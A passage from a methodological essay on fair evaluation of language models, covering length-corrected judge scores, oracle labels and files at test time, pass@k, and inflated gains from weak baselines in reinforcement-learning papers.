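A developer could exploit the correction by truncating every answer except the good ones, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. This raised the score of a doctored GPT-4 from 3.7 to 25.9. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered it to 12.2.

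### Does the correction agree with people?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested the corrected scores against human votes. They gave GPT-4 three different prompts and compared its answers with the usual baseline's. They also built AdapAlpaca, which works like a set of length brackets. It compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same 200-word interval. Win rates in percent:

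| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the regression is unreliable, because the uncorrected win rates are closer to the first column of human votes. But those votes compare answers of different lengths, while the regression estimates win rates at equal length, so the last column is a better test. The length-controlled win rates differ from that column by 1.9 to 9.5 points, and the uncorrected ones by 9.8 to 13.6. The regression is therefore an improvement, but it overcorrects in all three rows.

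Matching lengths also reduced the apparent benefit of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO raised the win rate of the largest TÜLU 2 model by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on the length-matched AdapAlpaca. For the smallest model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

Some recent benchmarks charge a fixed price for length instead. HealthBench is a set of medical questions from OpenAI, and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment for its Professional version:

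adjusted score = score − c × (characters in the answer − 2,000)

*MeditronFO* (2026) applies a length penalty of about 1.5 points per 500 characters to the main HealthBench test. Medical fine-tuning raised Apertus-70B's score by 10.0 points but also lengthened its answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The penalty reduces the gain to 4.6 points.

The choice of length penalty can matter more than the difference between two models. The penalty on HealthBench Hard is 2.7 times as high as on HealthBench Professional. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 on Hard and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.2. Their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, so KMed-31B must have led by about 3 points before the adjustment. With the Professional penalty, it would trail by about 4 points instead of 16.

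### When a longer answer is better

A correction for length can also discount real quality. Guo and Vosoughi acknowledge that lawyers and doctors may accept a longer summary if it is more complete. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, objects to the HealthBench penalty on these grounds. The system's answers under 2,000 characters had the worst average score, 0.47, because they left out required details, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that judges respond to the information in a long answer. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times, its win rate fell below 50 percent.

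A judge can still reward completeness when outputs are equal in length, but each system must fit its information into the same space. The MDIA developers similarly told their system to cut filler but keep details such as drug doses. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. If any competitor could get the same gain by asking its model for more detail, the gain is poor evidence for a new method. For a claim about a system, length can count as part of what users receive, so the score without length correction is relevant if the paper also reports the average length.

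Regression is also harder to use when the new method itself changes the length, because some of the benefit may come through longer answers, and the regression can remove that part along with the judge's bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) abandoned such an adjustment because it overcorrected, and instead assigned target lengths to the models and compared them at each target. Training for a new answer style had lowered the rate at which the model disclosed certain information by about 22 percentage points, and assigning lengths reproduced most of that drop. According to the paper, this shows that length is enough to produce most of the drop, but not that length actually caused it.

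## Correct answers and other reference material used at test time

Besides the length of the reference, experimenters have given systems information about whether an answer is correct, which document it comes from, or which files of a program need changing. Such a signal is fair only if the system could obtain it for a new input with no known answer. Otherwise it is oracle information, and the score does not show how well the system would work in use.

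| Signal | Could the system obtain it for a new input? |
|---|---|
| Compiler error in the program it has just written | Yes, by running the compiler |
| Result of a hidden unit test | No, though it may run tests that the user supplies |
| The document that contains the answer | Only if its own search finds the document |
| The correct dialogue state | No, it has only the state it worked out itself |
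| A signal that its answer is wrong | Yes from a calculator or a complaining user, no from a comparison with the reference |

A dialogue state is a program's record of what the user wants, such as "Italian, cheap, four people" for a restaurant booking. In normal use, a program that mistakes "four" for "fourteen" carries the error into later turns. Supplying a human-corrected record at every turn of an experiment removes such errors, much as supplying gold entities does in relation extraction.

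Whether it is fair to use unit tests at test time depends on who wrote them and when. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests for Python software. A model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Some of these tests already existed, and any programmer facing the report could run them. Others were added with the human fix. A repair system that tries several changes and keeps the one that passes these later tests depends on someone having already solved the problem.

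### Stopping at the right answer

In self-correction, a model answers a question, looks for problems in its answer, and answers again. Kim, Baldi and McAleer reported improvements of about 7 percent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 15 percent on CommonSenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that such experiments stopped asking for revisions as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

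They ran up to two rounds of revision with this rule, then two rounds without it. Questions in the third benchmark, HotpotQA, require combining several facts, which the models had to recall from memory.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
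| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose with the labels and fell without them. Some of the differences are small. On the 100-question HotpotQA test, for example, GPT-3.5 gained three correct answers with the labels and lost one without them.

In one GSM8K example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month's yogurt would cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it wrongly reported one and changed the answer to $37.50. With the labels, the program would have stopped at $75. Huang and colleagues attribute the large drop on CommonSenseQA to a similar cause. The wrong options often seem relevant to the question, and a request to find problems may push the model towards one.

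Stopping on correct answers can only help, because it prevents a revision from spoiling a correct answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect of a revision as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. The stopping rule sets H to zero, which leaves only the first term, and that term cannot be negative.

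In Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, the model first answered 2,921 questions correctly. Revision corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 89.3 to 88.2 percent. If the program had used the labels to keep the 2,921 correct answers, accuracy would have risen to 93.1 percent.

### What guessing gains under the same rule

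If the labels do most of the work, a method with no reasoning at all should gain from them too. Huang and colleagues tested this on CommonSenseQA by replacing the model's revisions with random guesses. Whenever an answer was wrong, the program picked one of the remaining options, and it stopped when it reached the correct one. With five options, a wrong first answer leaves four, so the expected accuracy after k guesses is

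A + (1 − A) × k / 4

For GPT-3.5, two guesses give 75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4 = 87.9 percent, compared with 89.7 for its own revisions. Against this baseline, its gain from self-correction shrinks from 13.9 points to 1.8. For GPT-4, two guesses give 91.0 percent, 5.5 points more than its own revisions. Four guesses always give 100 percent, as does one guess on a yes-or-no test.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers. Debate used no labels, but it generated many responses per problem, so they compared it with voting, which collects independent answers and takes the most common one. With nine responses per problem on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0 percent and voting 88.2 percent. If they had compared debate with a single response, they could have attributed a gain to the discussion that came from having more answers.

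### Newer models without the labels

Self-correction has done better in more recent experiments, even without labels. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models or model families on several kinds of task. In SAT problems, the model has to make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the table gives results for its multiple-choice part.

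| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

SAT answers are hard to find but easy to check, and checking takes only the formula, which is part of the input. Revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1 percent of SAT problems, but in up to 13.3 percent of the questions on other benchmarks. A user could even have a short program check each SAT answer and stop when one is correct. This version of the stopping rule would be fair because it works on formulas that nobody has solved.

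These gains do not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. The baseline used one model call and revision used two or three, and Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting.

Other results are less favourable. Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights, and revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The models did not all use the same prompts and settings, so these counts are better evidence that results vary than that particular models revise well or badly. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models up to five rounds of revision, and accuracy mostly stayed flat after the first one or two.

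A system can also learn when to revise its first answer. Zhang trained a classifier to decide this from the first answer, using signals such as the model's confidence. The classifier needed the correct answers only for training, so it can run on new questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not show that the test data was kept separate for every model. The classifier also failed badly in some cases. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal test, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but using the classifier left it at 56.1 percent.

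### Handing over the files to edit

The software projects in SWE-bench contain about 3,000 files on average, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, to pick files that matched the bug report. For analysis, they also ran an "oracle" setting in which the model received the files that the true fix edits. The percentages of problems solved were:

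| Model | Files found by BM25 | Files edited by the true fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.97 | 4.80 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70 | 3.97 |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70 | 3.01 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Claude 2 leads in both columns. But if a paper compared SWE-Llama with the right files to Claude 2 with BM25, SWE-Llama would appear to solve twice as many problems. SWE-Llama may benefit so much from the right files because its developers trained it on prompts that contained the relevant code.

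More detailed information from the fix raises the score further. When the researchers showed Claude 2 only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.93 percent. They describe the oracle setting as less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files to change. The setting can also leave out files that the fix does not touch but that are needed to understand the bug.

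### Recognizing the right attempt

Pass@k relies on a similar oracle. It counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, so a user would reach that score only by always recognizing a correct attempt. Pass@k is also the natural counterpart of random guessing for open questions such as those in GSM8K. A program that requests up to three fresh answers and uses the label to stop at the first correct one will score exactly pass@3.

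Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, calculate pass@k for each problem from N attempts, of which C are correct, and then average over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong attempts) / (ways to choose any k attempts)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 56 ways to choose five wrong attempts and 252 ways to choose any five. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. A user who cannot tell which attempts are correct and picks one at random has only a 20 percent chance of getting a correct one.

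The difference can grow with the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When voting or a model that scores answers chose the final one, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that more attempts make a good one more likely to appear but no easier to recognize.

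Even a fairly accurate checker loses much of the benefit. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 attempts at each of 512 GSM8K questions and a checker whose verdicts were deliberately corrupted:

| Verdicts reversed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

The first row equals pass@32, and the last is no better than picking an attempt without checking. A 10 percent error rate lowers the score by 24 points because wrong attempts often greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose only one of 32 attempts is correct. The checker will probably approve it, but it will also approve about three of the 31 wrong ones. Choosing at random among the approved attempts gives the correct answer about a quarter of the time.

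Better ways of choosing among responses can recover much of the loss. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, generated 100 responses per question on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 68.4 percent for the first response, 72.2 for voting and 87.7 for Weaver, their method for combining 33 models that judge answers. Pass@100 was 91.9. However, Weaver needs the correct answers to about 1 percent of the test questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the share of responses that are correct. Nobody could calculate that share for a new question, so users might not get the full 87.7.

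Pass@k is a realistic score when users have a reliable checker. A program such as Lean can check a formal mathematical proof using only the statement and the proof, so it works equally well on unsolved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, Brown and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system. But the tests that identify the successful attempt include those that came with the human fix. Users without such tests would probably solve less than 56 percent, even with 250 attempts.

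The same problem affects cost comparisons. Five attempts by DeepSeek solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. DeepSeek saves money only for someone who can tell at little cost which of the five attempts works.

### What an oracle run can establish

Researchers have good reason to run systems with oracle information, because it shows what a perfect component would be worth. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, did this for the search for the right files. They gave three repair models the same 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified and changed only the list of suggested files:

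| Source of the suggested files | Available for a new bug report? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, the repair model searches by itself | Yes | 44.7% |
| Predicted by the small model Qwen4B | Yes | 48.9% |
| Predicted by the small model Gemma4E4B | Yes | 49.1% |
| Edited by the true fix | No | 52.4% |

Supplying the correct files adds 7.7 points, and the two small models already achieve more than half of that gain. Better search has limits, since the repair models in the last row failed on nearly half the problems even with the correct files. On *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps, the best model solved only 5.69 percent of the problems when given the correct files. Researchers should therefore also work on how these systems write and test repairs.

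Giving every system the same oracle information does not necessarily produce a fair ranking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, gave three repair systems the files and line numbers of the true fix, but not its code. They then counted how many problems each system would solve if someone could pick the best of ten repairs. The percentages are for SWE-bench Lite:

| System | Its own search | True locations | True locations, best of ten |
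|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0 | 40.3 | 51.0 |
| KGCompass | 29.3 | 43.0 | 56.3 |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7 | 39.0 | 48.7 |

ExpeRepair is the best system with its own search and the worst with the true locations. The first column is the one that matters to a user. The second is more useful to someone who has a better search program and wants to choose a repair system to go with it.

The true locations also hurt performance in some cases. ExpeRepair solved 43 problems only with the locations and 24 others only without them. Calling the oracle score an upper bound is therefore misleading, as it is for the reference length. *OdinEval* (2026), a program repair benchmark, more carefully describes its oracle setting as "an upper-bound condition for localization, not a realistic deployment setting", and adds that the score does not estimate what an ideal repair system would achieve.

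Huang and colleagues complain that some papers on self-correction mentioned their use of labels only in less prominent sections. The results table is a better place to disclose it, under the same conditions as for the reference length. A row label such as "Files edited by the true fix" is more informative than "oracle". If a system uses the correct answer to decide when to stop or which attempt to keep, the table also needs a row that applies the same rule to random guesses or fresh attempts.

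## The same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts

A language model's score depends on how it is tested, even when it gets no help from the reference answers. The experimenter writes the prompt, sets the sampling randomness, length limit and number of attempts, and chooses a program to extract the final answer. Some of these choices can change the same model's score by more than ten points. If researchers test a model with poor settings, train it and test it again, they may credit the training with a gain that only makes up for those settings.

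Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The baseline is usually the same model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison looks well matched.

### One model, five prompts

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave the 500 competition problems of MATH500 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any training of their own, with five different prompts:

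| Prompt | Correct (%) | Answers the scoring program could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Sober, which prescribes the wording of the last line | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Qwen's default prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt both tell the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The default puts this instruction in the system message, a field for standing instructions, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question. Their scores differ by 13.8 points. The highest-scoring of the five prompts is lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, although Shao and colleagues note that random text does not always help.

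Part of the difference comes from answer extraction. The scoring program searches the model's text for a final answer in a set format and marks the problem wrong if it finds none. With the default prompt, it could not read 21 percent of the answers, some of which may have been right. But extraction can't explain the whole difference, since the "Math Problem:" prompt left even more answers unreadable and still scored higher than the default.

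Prompts also affect how the model solves a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solution as Python code and predicts the output without running it. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for Python raised the score by 15 points.

### Temperature, output limits and luck

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the testing program then picks one. The temperature T controls how random the pick is:

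adjusted probability = p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the more probable token. Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the program samples one. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of at least 0.9.

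Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the sampling settings for nine models on three mathematics tests. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, changing only the random seed could move a score by up to 15 points. With so few problems, one or two lucky answers can raise a score enough to make a training method look successful.

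Scores also depend on the computer and the testing software. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues also scored two models with two popular testing programs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B got 26.6 with both, but s1.1-7B got 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other, so the second program doubled the gap between the models.

An output limit stops the model after a set number of tokens, whether or not it has reached an answer. In the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues reviewed, the limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A low limit most hurts models that write long answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 16,363 tokens per AIME 2024 problem for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, a version of that model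 with further reinforcement learning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would therefore cut off more than half of the baseline's answers but fewer than half of the trained model's.

Researchers also combine several attempts in different ways. Suppose a model tries a problem 64 times and gets it right 20 times, and the right answer is its most common one.

- avg@64, the average over the attempts, gives it 31 percent for the problem.
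- maj@64, the voting described earlier, gives it 100 percent.
- pass@64 also gives it 100 percent.

Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it on average, so avg@64 is comparable with a single attempt, unlike the other two. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but give the baseline far fewer attempts, sometimes only one. The model in the earlier pass@k example has a 20 percent chance of solving each problem, so comparing five attempts with one would show a gain of 47 percentage points without any training.

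### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve mathematical reasoning with a single training example, random rewards, or the model's own confidence as the reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including some of these. They compared the score each paper gave for its model before training with the same model's scores in Qwen's official releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

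Most of the seven papers reported starting scores that were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below other groups' measurements of the untrained model. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts and settings could have produced such gains without any training. They suspect that the low starting scores came from badly chosen prompt formats, weak answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and low output limits.

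Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the models, so the causes they name are partly guesses. Prabhu is also an author of the Hochlehnert paper, so the critique and the scores it relies on are not fully independent. Some of Qwen's official scores also come from prompts with a few solved examples, which the trained models did not always have. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this is not fully fair, but argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat an aid that requires no training. Their comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether the training is worth doing, but measuring how much the training changed the model requires using the same prompt before and after.

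### Recomputing the gains on MATH500

In *Spurious Rewards*, the clearest case, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The true reward goes to correct answers. The random reward goes with probability one half to any answer, right or wrong. The format reward goes to any boxed answer, and the incorrect reward only to answers that match a chosen wrong one. An early version of the paper reported gains of 28.8 points with the true reward and 21.4 with the random one.

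Those gains start from 49.4, the score with Qwen's default prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 for the same model on the same test, and papers on two other training methods, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, give 63.6 and 64.8. If the trained models' scores stay where they are, the higher starting score removes 14.9 points from every gain:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 |
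|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Incorrect | 74.0 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |

The format reward's gain almost disappears. The random reward's gain falls from about three quarters of the true reward's to less than half, which weakens the claim that random rewards nearly match true ones.

The calculation assumes that the trained models' scores would stay the same in a better setup. One reader of the critique objected that a better setup might raise every score by 15 points, including those after training, in which case the reported gains would be correct. The critics agreed that ideally all the models would be retested in one setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They added that their main point did not depend on retesting, because if changing the settings raises accuracy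 as much as training does, the training has not been shown to improve reasoning.

An equal rise for all the models is unlikely, because it would put the model trained with the true reward at 93.1, ten points above the 82.9 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. A smaller rise for that model is possible, and would put the true reward's gain between 13.9 and 28.8 points.

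### The response from the criticized authors

Shao and colleagues supplied better evidence than either side had at first. They repeated the training with each of the five prompts in the table above, using the same prompt in training and testing. The models trained with the Qwen default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar scores, although their starting scores ranged from 49.4 to 63.2. The gain with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt must therefore be about 14 points smaller than with the default, which is close to the critics' correction.

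*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, describes the team's results as robust across prompts. That is fair if it means that training still helps with a better prompt, but the size of the gain varies with the prompt. The post also links to released models, so the critics' complaint about missing models no longer applies to *Spurious Rewards*.

The random reward also makes a useful control, much like the null features described earlier. It keeps the training procedure but removes the information about which answers are right. With the figures from the longer version of the paper, the true reward's gain splits into two parts:

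29.1 = 21.4 (training with a random reward) + 7.7 (information in the true reward)

A low starting score inflates the 21.4-point gain but not the difference between the two trained models, where it cancels out. Whichever baseline is right, the model trained with correct rewards leads by about eight points, and that lead is the evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learns something extra from correct rewards on this test.

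Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the probability, so it restrains rare tokens more than common ones, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write code, and the share of its answers containing code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average. Random rewards also usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The Llama models and one OLMo model do not write code in their answers, and another OLMo model almost always does but is less accurate when it does.

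The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points. The abstract now includes a warning that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without "genuine capability improvements". The paper's ICML 2026 summary recommends that researchers test several model families and include spurious rewards as controls.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another criticized paper, reports that training a smaller Qwen model on one problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0 to 73.6. The abstract of the published version has since added that only 8.6 of those 37.6 points go beyond format correction. One example in the paper shows the problem with the baseline. Before training, the model responded to a question about a cubic equation by repeating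 the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer.

### Testing old and new models in one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested trained models and the models they were trained from on six mathematics benchmarks, using one software package and one type of processor. They averaged ten runs for the smallest benchmarks and three for the others. They used the best temperature and top-p for each model. They also used the prompt format each model's developers intended, because instruction-tuned models do badly without that format, while some base models do better without it.

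Tu and colleagues did a similar exercise with 32 attempts per problem, reporting the average, and with one family of prompts for all the models. It took about 3,500 processor-hours. Some of the scores they compared:

| Model | Test | Score in the original report | How the report measured it | Tu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | pass@1 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | five sampled answers | 31.5 |
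| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | pass@1 | 38.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | avg@32 | 66.5 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | pass@1 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | pass@1 | 85.7 |
| DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | avg@32 | 51.6 |

Tu and colleagues caution that some original reports used a different metric or different sampling settings, so a difference in the table does not necessarily mean that a model was worse than its developers thought. They treat the table as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the setup. Two of these scores rose, so the errors do not all favor the new models.

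A lower score for a trained model also says little about the gain from training, because the baseline's score may fall too. STILL-3, Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and both groups tested that model in the same setup. On AIME 2024:

| Model | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Gain | Tu and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | – | 31.2 | – |
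| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 30.9 | −0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 31.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 38.5 | 7.4 |

The two groups agree that Open-RS3 gained almost nothing and that DeepScaleR improved by seven or eight points. They differ on STILL-3, but Hochlehnert and colleagues did not consider its gain significant, because scores from single runs of these models typically varied by about five points. Ten runs on 30 problems can still leave an error of several points.

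### Gains that survive

Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not previously learned to reason at length. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3 to 79.4. Tu and colleagues measured a gain of 11.5 points between the same two models on their version of the test. The method claim that reinforcement learning improves the base model is therefore well supported on this benchmark. A system claim is harder to defend, because Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored about 83 in both studies.

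The gains also depended on the age of the problems. Oat-Zero raised the score from 20.7 to 28.0 on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting to older benchmarks. Equal settings cannot correct for test problems that appear in the training text. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80 percent of each problem, it still answered 58 percent of the MATH500 problems correctly, but none of those from AIME 2025.

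The gains from fine-tuning on another model's written solutions held up better. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scored 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from.

Tu and colleagues cite several results that would be hard to reproduce by sampling the untrained model more often, and they do not conclude that reinforcement learning is ineffective. ProRL, a long training run with periodic resets, reportedly produced a model that solved problems its starting model did not solve through repeated sampling, with the largest gains where the starting model had done badly. Another group gave extra reward to correct but unlikely proofs, and the model then proved more theorems when it had many attempts. Some studies found larger gains when they required valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

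*Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning works across models and tasks, but training on one example or with inaccurate rewards works mainly when the untrained model already has a high pass@k on the task. A method that looks good on Qwen and MATH500 may therefore fail on a task the model cannot yet do, even if the original comparison was fair.

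### Why one budget is not enough

Even when both models get the same number of attempts, the number chosen can change which one scores higher. Suppose model A always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the others, while model B has a 30 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. If one success is enough to count a problem as solved, A scores 50 with any number of attempts, while B scores 30 with one attempt, 51 with two and 83 with five. A paper could truthfully report that A leads by 20 points with one attempt or that B leads by 33 with five.

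A score-against-budget curve shows both results. The experimenter puts the inference budget on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one, and draws a line for each system. If one line is higher everywhere, that system is better at any budget tested. If the lines cross, the better choice depends on how much the user can spend. Hochlehnert and colleagues give three points on such curves for several trained models. The table has their lead over their starting models in pass@k on AIME 2024:

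| Trained model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| s1.1-7B | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

DeepScaleR's lead nearly disappears when both models get five attempts. Its training seems to have made it more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve in a few tries. That helps users who want one answer, but it is weak evidence of a new ability. The lead of s1.1-7B more than doubles, so reporting only single attempts would understate the effect of its training. With only 30 problems, the differences of two or three points mean little.

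Tu and colleagues want every paper on this kind of training to include a pass@k curve, with at least three random seeds, and to state the exact number of attempts for both systems being compared. They also suggest summarizing the curve by the area under it, which is less sensitive to a single choice of k. Pass@k still relies on someone being able to recognize the right attempt, so a system without a checker needs a curve showing the accuracy of its majority answer instead.

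Two models given the same number of attempts may use different numbers of tokens. By Tu and colleagues' medians, ten attempts by DeepScaleR on AIME 2024 use about as many tokens as six by its starting model. Plotting the results against tokens instead of attempts would therefore shift the starting model's line to the right relative to DeepScaleR's and increase DeepScaleR's lead. For a user, the better horizontal axis is whichever resource is scarce, usually tokens, money or waiting time.

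### Several agents or one

Multi-agent systems divide a task among several copies of a language model, or several different models. One may plan, another search for facts and a third check the answer. These systems usually generate far more text than one model answering once, so a lead over that baseline could come from the extra computation. Debate among copies of a model had this problem in the experiment described earlier. It lost to voting when both used the same number of responses.

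*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems on tasks that require combining several facts. Both kinds of system get the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. Across several model families, single agents consistently matched or beat the multi-agent systems.

The paper explains the result with the data processing inequality from information theory. Suppose one agent reads a set of documents C and sends a message M to a second agent, which has to find the answer A from the message alone. Then

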